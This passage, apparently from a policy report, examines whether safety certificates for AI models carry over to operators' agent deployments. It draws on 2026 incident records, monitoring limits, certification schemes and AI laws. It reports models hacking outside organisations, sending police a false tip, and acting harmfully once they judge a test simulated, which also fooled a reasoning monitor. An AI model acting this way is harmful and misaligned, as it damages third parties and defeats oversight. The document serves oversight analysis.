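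Developers also choose most of what they publish. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, but his favourable view depends on presuming that it is not leaving out the worst. Outsiders can do little to check this. Anthropic has agreed to give an independent evaluation organisation wide access to its records and staff, which should help with checking its account of the four hacking incidents.

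Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. Both judgements are reasonable, but a lack of reports from customers is weak evidence for them, because customers may not notice an incident. When Anthropic first contacted the three organisations its models had broken into, it reached two, and neither had detected anything. If operators noticed and reported only one incident in 20, there would be a 36 per cent chance that 20 separate incidents produced no reports.

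Anthropic tried to measure how often the behaviour occurs by rebuilding parts of the incidents as tests. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network.

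### What a developer can see of its customers' agents

When a developer hosts the model for an operator, every round of the agent's work passes through the developer's machines. With the invoice agent, the developer could read the invoice, the model's request to transfer money, and whatever the harness returns. It could not see whether the person who approved the transfer had read it, or whether the bank sent the money. According to the TechRadar article, laboratories can see their agents' messages and calls, but only the customer can see the effects of those calls.

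The traffic may not show what the agent had permission to do, either. A payment to a new supplier could be routine at one company and forbidden at another. Anthropic's scan of 481 million records was simpler because the tests were supposed to be offline, so any sign of internet access was suspicious. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records (1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. At the same rate, ten million daily tasks would produce about 190,000 reviews a day, which is feasible for a model but not for people. But many operators' agents use the internet all day, so the same first pass would flag far too many records. The developer would need each operator's rules to filter them more accurately.

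Many operators use a model in ways that leave the developer with even less to look at:

- **Deleted records.** Anthropic discovered the January incident in August because it still had the logs. If it had kept them for 90 days, which the TechRadar article calls typical, they would have been gone by the start of May. Customers with confidential data may insist that the developer delete its records much sooner.
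- **Other companies' clouds.** An operator may use the model through a cloud company that hosts it. The cloud company then handles the traffic, and the developer sees only what their agreement allows.
- **Open weights.** If the developer has published the model's trained parameters, operators can run it on their own machines. The developer receives no traffic, and it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

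Methods for monitoring deployed systems are still unsettled. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring in three workshops and a literature review. At another NIST workshop in May 2026, the more than 400 participants stressed that incident responders need to see into deployed systems and know which company is responsible for what, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that ordinary network monitoring can miss an agent's unauthorised actions. Incidents are also hard to reproduce, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. If an operator reports a failure, the developer might therefore be unable to recreate it, and so unable to tell whether other operators have the same problem.

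### Which deployments the risk reports cover

Developers publish their own safety conclusions in system cards and in risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models more broadly. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Its main concern is heavy use of a model by powerful organisations, such as AI developers and governments. A model that writes much of their critical code, for example, might insert vulnerabilities or manipulate decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

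That conclusion could be correct even if agents regularly misdirected payments at small companies, because such losses would contribute little to a catastrophe. The conclusion also depends on safeguards. The review by METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, refers to specified security and monitoring safeguards being present, so an operator without equivalent safeguards would need a separate argument.

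Another of Anthropic's risk reports assesses certain featured models for the danger of new chemical and biological weapons. It describes how people use these models and what Anthropic does to reduce the risk, and it treats other models separately. This approach makes sense for a danger that depends mainly on what a model knows, but it would be less useful to an operator deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

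System cards rely heavily on tests before release, and Anthropic acknowledges the limits of these tests. Its own did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave as it did. None combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain. It calls the design of evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in deployment an open research problem, so its system card can hardly serve as a certificate for every operator.

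### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on its task or the means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys malicious text in an invoice, but includes one that decides for itself to exceed its authority. Such incidents are close to the threat that control evaluations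 address. But the operator can lose money either way, and may need a long investigation to find out which kind of failure occurred.

The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, as happened in Anthropic's tests. They say organisations should define the boundaries of each agent's task, monitor the model, harness, machines and network, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. After an incident, they advise organisations to pause similar agents and restart them only after checking that the safeguards work, for instance by replaying the incident. A developer that followed this advice after finding a fault in the model itself might have to pause the agents of all 5,000 operators.

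The practices also call for a risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and allow one assessment to cover several runs. Deciding how similar those runs must be is a smaller version of deciding whether an evaluation result transfers from one deployment to another.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The TechRadar article criticises this focus. By its author's count, about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The author also objects that the guidance leaves out the accounts and credentials through which a deployed agent acts.

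The criticism is partly right. The agencies do tell laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and records with them. They also say the practices may apply to companies that deploy agents. But the guidance is not binding, and an outsider has to wait until the laboratory discovers the incident and works out whom to call. The critic, whose company has an interest in selling security, recommends that businesses keep their own logs for longer and write notification terms into their contracts. Both would help whether or not the laboratories follow the guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST may turn to agentic AI in a later phase.

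### Detection delays and irreversible harm

If someone keeps watching an agent and can stop it, Singh's theorem about behaviour after certification no longer applies. The harm may still exceed the certificate's limit if the agent does enough before anyone stops it. The delays in 2026 were often long. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates for the false tip, and the TechRadar article gives those for OpenAI and Google.

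| Incident | What ended the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in AISI's tests act against outsiders | AISI's security team notices | 3 days |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | Anthropic discovers it | 72 days |
| The same false tip | Anthropic tells the police | 81 days |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian system | OpenAI notifies Australia | 84 days |
| A Google model breaches three companies | Google confirms it | About 4 months |
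| An early version of Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | Anthropic discovers it | About 7 months |

These delays occurred at organisations with unusual expertise and full access to their own records. Most had not set up live monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so better systems could detect it much faster. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

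The payment assistants are capped at 10,000 euros a day, so a 72-day delay would allow losses of up to 720,000 euros at one operator and 2.16 billion euros across all 3,000.

A monitor can also miss things. If it catches each harmful act with probability d, independently of the others, the average number it misses before the first one it catches is

(1 − d)/d.

At a detection rate of 50 per cent, that is one missed act on average, and at 10 per cent it is nine. The formula is too optimistic if the monitor misses every act for the same reason, because it could then miss a thousand in a row. This could happen with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. Anthropic found that such a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

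An operator can sometimes recover a misdirected payment but can't undo the leak of a customer list, so a monitor has to block the leak before it happens. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. These results are encouraging for operators who use these safeguards, but they again come from tests on known cases.

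Participants in NIST's workshop warned that failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A developer that raises the alarm could save time by cutting off the operator's access to the model, but that would also stop the operator's harmless agents, perhaps mid-task.

Even if a developer withdraws a certificate as soon as it learns of a fault, the certificate will have been wrong since the fault appeared. In the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip, an operator relying on such a certificate for Haiku 4.5 would have had no reason to doubt it.

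## How other certification schemes and AI laws handle untested settings

Companies were selling certified products for use in untested settings long before anyone sold AI agents. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls. FIPS 140-3, which American and Canadian agencies apply jointly, covers cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and creates encryption keys. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electronics in cars. Aviation authorities issue type certificates for aircraft designs.

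| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 | ISO 26262 component | Aircraft type certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | One version of a product | One version of a module | A part built for an unknown car | A design |
| Under which conditions? | The configuration in a document called the Security Target | The environments where a laboratory tested it | Assumptions the supplier wrote down | Stated operating limits |
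| Who checks a new setting? | The buyer | A laboratory, or the vendor or user at their own risk | The company that builds the part into a car | The authority, for a modification; the installer, for each aircraft |
| What ends the cover? | A new version, unless the certifier extends the certificate | Expiry, a security flaw or a user's modification | A false assumption | Suspension or withdrawal by the authority |

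### Products that change after certification

Common Criteria (2022) warns in its introduction that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. Buyers have to judge whether the product suits their situation. Approving the product for use in its full surroundings, including people and buildings, is a separate decision that the standard does not cover. The standard also leaves out most organisational and personnel measures, though it accepts that they can add a lot of security.

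A certificate can cover only some of the configurations a product supports. For one Cisco firewall, sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* quotes a note that clustering, which joins several firewalls into one, "is not tested and is out of scope". A customer who turns on clustering is using the firewall in a configuration that the certificate doesn't cover.

A certificate also doesn't cover new versions of a product, so one issued for version 1.0 doesn't apply to version 1.0.1, according to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) set minimum rules for extending certificates, which national bodies could add to. The Swedish certification body CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) follows a 2024 version of those rules and offers two options, maintenance and re-evaluation.

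Maintenance is for minor changes, and IPA, which runs Japan's national scheme, limits it to changes that developers can verify on their own responsibility. After several rounds of maintenance, the developer must also check the total change since the original evaluation. An operator who adjusts an agent's instructions every week could usefully make the same check, because many small changes may add up to a substantially different agent.

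An unchanged product can become less secure as attackers improve. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* explains that maintenance considers only changes to the product. Someone has to evaluate the product again to learn whether it resists newly discovered attacks.

Common Criteria also lets evaluators reuse earlier results when a product runs on top of something already evaluated, such as an application on a smart card's chip, but they still evaluate the combination. For an AI agent, the model would be the base and the harness would be the part on top. A certificate for the model would then shorten an operator's evaluation, but the model and harness would still need to be evaluated together.

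American aviation rules certify a design separately from each aircraft built to it. The type certificate covers the design and its operating limits. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match the approved design and be in a condition to fly safely. A company fitting a different navigation system can obtain a supplemental type certificate for that modification and use it on other aircraft of the same type. The installer must still determine whether the modification is compatible with earlier ones on each aircraft. If the design changes enough, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

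An AI version of this system would need a certificate for the model and harness, approvals for add-ons such as a payment tool, and an inspection of each operator's deployment. The inspections would be hard to pay for. Inspecting an airliner adds little to its high price, but one round of red-teaming at the assumed $8,000 could cost more than a small company spends on its agent.

### Moving a cryptographic module

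FIPS 140-3 has unusually explicit rules for untested settings. An accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate the result. They publish an entry listing the module's version and the operating systems and hardware on which the laboratory tested it.

Suppose a vendor has a validated software module, and a customer wants to run it on a computer that isn't on the list. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) offers three ways to do this at the lowest security level:

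- A laboratory can retest the module. It repeats the algorithm tests and runs the full set of regression tests in the new environment. If the module depends on a source of random numbers there, that source needs its own validation. NIST then adds the environment to the entry and gives it the same assurance as the original.
- The vendor can affirm that the module works there, provided that the operating system is compatible and the source code needs no changes. The vendor takes all the responsibility, and has to update the module's security policy, a public document with instructions for its use.
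- The user can move the module and affirm that it works, under similar conditions. A user who modifies the module loses the validation, though recompiling it is allowed if the security policy explains how.

When the vendor or user only affirms that a module works in a new environment, NIST "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" or the strength of its keys. The module can still count as compliant, even though no independent party has checked it there.

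NIST has good reason to be cautious. Keys are only as strong as the random numbers used to create them, and a module may get those numbers from the computer it runs on, so unchanged code could create weaker keys on another machine. NIST's *Caveats*, a list of warnings for certificates, includes one for modules that take their randomness from outside. Under another, a module counts as validated only if the user installs and configures it as the security policy specifies.

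wolfSSL, which sells cryptographic software, thinks that relying on vendors' affirmations could damage trust in the whole programme. It accepts that an affirmation may be enough for some users, but objects to the claim that code counts as validated wherever it compiles unchanged. The company has a commercial interest in customers preferring tested environments. Its objection is still a fair one, because a buyer who sees only the word "validated" may not know whether a laboratory or the vendor vouches for it.

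For hardware, NIST has gone further and worked out how much testing different changes require. The laboratory fully tests at least one device. The tests for a similar device on the same certificate depend on how it differs:

| Difference from the tested device | Testing required |
|---|---|
| Hard drive of another capacity | None, beyond analysis and proof that the device exists |
| Another type of flash memory | A small selection of tests |
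| Solid-state drive instead of a hard disk | Complete regression tests |
| Another main processor | Complete regression tests |

A table like this would solve much of the problem of grouping deployments. Engineers can write one for storage devices because they understand how a device's security depends on its parts. For agents, a new set of review instructions can change test results even though it might look equivalent to a larger hard drive. In Gringras's experiment, one such change lowered a model's bias score by 22 points.

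A full validation lasts five years, though NIST may revoke it earlier if someone finds a security flaw or false information in the application. When a validation expires, it moves to a "historical" list, and government agencies decide for themselves whether the module is still worth the risk. The validation of any other module that contains the expired one can move to the list too. Likewise, if an operator's agent were certified on the basis of the model's certificate, the agent's certificate would need a new basis when the model's certificate ended.

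The programme has struggled to keep up with demand. To shorten the queue, NIST introduced interim validations, which last two years and require only a review for completeness. It can also drop a module whose review is unfinished after two years. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) said automation meant to relieve these bottlenecks was still being piloted. At this pace, reviewers would still be working on one version of Mythos when customers had moved on to the next.

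### The same rules applied to agents

In the invented case, the developer would list one tested environment in its entry, its own coding agent. The 1,500 operators with coding agents might argue that their agents are compatible with it, but operators with payment assistants could not make that argument.

| | Operator's coding agent | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What would the developer assert? | In its own test, the safeguards kept a hostile coding agent below a stated success rate | Nothing about payments, until someone tests them |
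| What would the operator verify? | That it runs the same model and harness, with the permitted tools and the monitor on, and that staff answer alarms as quickly as in the test | All of this, and that its payment cap works |
| What would remain untested? | Whether the monitor recognises an attack in this operator's code, and how reviewers respond to it | Whether the monitor or the reviewers would stop a hostile model from paying the wrong account |

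If the developer followed NIST's practice, it would make no claim about the 1,500 coding agents either. Their operators could affirm that they had met the conditions, and a careful operator's affirmation would have some value. But checking settings is much easier than checking whether a hostile model would get past the operator's reviewers, which would require a red team.

The rules also depend on knowing what counts as a modification. A cryptographic module accepts any data the user wants to encrypt, and that data cannot change how the module works. An operator's instructions are also input, but they can change what the agent does. If a certifier treated new instructions as a modification, nearly all 5,000 operators would invalidate the certificate on their first day. Treating them as ordinary input would let one certificate cover agents that behave very differently. A workable rule might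 permit changes within tested limits, such as new supplier names, and require a retest for a new kind of task, but someone would first have to find those limits by experiment.

### Parts designed for an unknown car

ISO 26262 uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part whose supplier doesn't know the final setting, such as a chip sold to many car manufacturers before they have designed their cars. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about what it doesn't know, then bases the part's safety requirements, design, analysis and validation on them.

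Renesas, a chip maker, says these parts are meant for cars where the integrator can establish that the assumptions are valid. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* is stricter and requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about how the part will be used.

Suppose a chip in a power-steering system can detect a fault but can't switch off the motor. The chip maker's safety analysis assumes that another part will switch it off within 20 milliseconds of a warning. If the car's engineers find that their part takes 50 milliseconds, the analysis doesn't apply to that car, even though the chip works as it did for its maker. The engineers can speed up the other part or choose a different chip.

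A developer could sell a model and harness in the same way, much as Bensalem and colleagues propose with their contracts between layers. The developer might state the assumption that someone stops the agent within five minutes of an alarm. An operator whose staff read alarms the next morning would then know that the developer's result didn't apply.

This exercise can also show that an assumption is badly chosen. Car engineers use the term fault-tolerant time interval for how long a system can run with a fault before becoming dangerous. If a payment operator can afford to lose 2,000 euros and its assistant can pay 500 at a time, the fifth wrong payment exceeds the limit. The assistant could send five within seconds, so a five-minute response would be much too slow. The developer would do better to assume that an alarm automatically holds all further payments, which an operator can test in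 an afternoon.

The approach works well for assumptions that someone has thought to write down. Chip makers have decades of experience with temperature, voltage and timing, so they know most of the questions to ask. Model developers know far less about which features of a company matter, and operators can't verify assumptions they have never seen.

The method has been difficult to apply even in the car industry. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analyses problems in applying it when car makers, their suppliers and chip companies share the work. *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* criticises the standard for including the concept without giving a systematic process for it. Unclear instructions would be an even bigger problem with 5,000 operators, many of them without a safety engineer.

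### Where the comparison breaks down

Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 deal with attackers outside the product. Moving a module to a new computer may make it fail, and the new computer may be easier to break into. But a hostile model, unlike the module, would also look for weaknesses in its new setting. It could quickly exploit an operator's mistake that might stay harmless for years around ordinary software.

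These products also have a fixed set of functions. Two versions of a module can share a FIPS certificate only if they offer the same approved services, use the same cryptography and, apart from permitted differences, have the same finite state model. That model lists every condition the module can be in. Nobody can write such a list for a language model. Baheri and Wei's filter comes closest, but its states describe only the agent's surroundings.

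Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect emissions tests, which products don't normally do. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had passed the official tests for years, and the discrepancy was discovered after researchers measured emissions in real driving. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. If a model learned to behave differently in tests, there might be no such code to find, so measurements in real use would be even more important.

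Regulators certify airliners without testing every combination of weather, faults and human error, and passengers still have good reason to trust those aircraft. Engineers build in safety margins, pilots stay within published limits, and authorities investigate accidents and can order changes to every aircraft of a type. Requiring AI agents to be tested in every possible situation would set a stricter standard than aviation has ever met.

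The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail when it relies on assumptions about how people will respond. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading activated a system that pushed the nose down. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed how pilots would respond without simulating that specific fault and all the alerts it triggered. Every 737 MAX depended on the same untested assumption. An AI developer that assumes operators' staff will respond correctly to alarms could make the same mistake at thousands of companies, whose staff have far less training than airline pilots.

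The older schemes are therefore more useful for dividing responsibility than for estimating risk. An agent's certificate could adopt their version numbers, written conditions and expiry dates almost unchanged. But their arguments for reusing a test result mostly depend on knowing how a product works, and nobody yet knows this about large language models.

### Who has duties under AI law

AI laws can place duties on the model's developer, the company that supplies a finished system, or the system's user. No current rule in these laws requires a control evaluation of each operator's deployment or treats a good result for a model as proof that the deployments built on it are safe.

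| Rule | Who has the duties? | What does someone check? | Does this include single deployments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer | The model | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for its user | The finished system | Only if the deployment is itself a new high-risk system |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very large developers | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Only if the framework does |
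| California AB 1405 | Auditors | The auditor's registration | No |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Their internal controls | Not among the announced steps |

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. It has also required developers to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. A developer could use a control evaluation to help meet these duties, but the result would apply only to the model and setting tested.

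For finished systems, the Act's rules mostly apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider must show that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. For most of these uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The system's user must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

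An operator that turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess that system, whatever tests the model has passed. This is the closest current law comes to requiring evidence for a deployment. But a vendor that sells one hiring agent to 1,000 employers assesses it once, and the employers don't repeat the assessment. The assessment also doesn't have to include a red team that plays a hostile model. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the 3,000 payment assistants would probably fall outside these rules.

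An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors every year to check that they follow it. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. The law has no duties for ordinary business users, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

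The law comes closest to control evaluations in its rules on models that evade oversight. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them, outside a controlled test, to evade their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They would probably not have to report an agent that deceived an operator's accountant about an invoice. The law therefore focuses mostly on the developer's own premises, where control evaluations are already easiest to run.

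Auditors check whether the developer complies with its own framework. They can ask for the results of tests in customers' settings if the framework requires those tests, but they have little to audit if it doesn't mention those settings. The framework must explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need another review, but the law as Hunton describes it has no similar rule for when an operator adds tools or permissions.

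TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both have a point, because accountants know how to check whether a company kept its promises but have no accepted method for judging whether a test at the developer is any evidence about a payment assistant. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, which leaves some time to develop one. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

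California's AB 1405 would regulate auditors, much as CREST accredits testing firms. The 2025 version of the bill would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covers, and would let the public report misconduct. A registry could help an operator avoid an incompetent or dishonest auditor, but it would not require anyone to commission an audit or specify which deployments an audit should include.

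The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also leaves operators out. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). His appointment does not give operators a right to see the auditors' findings.
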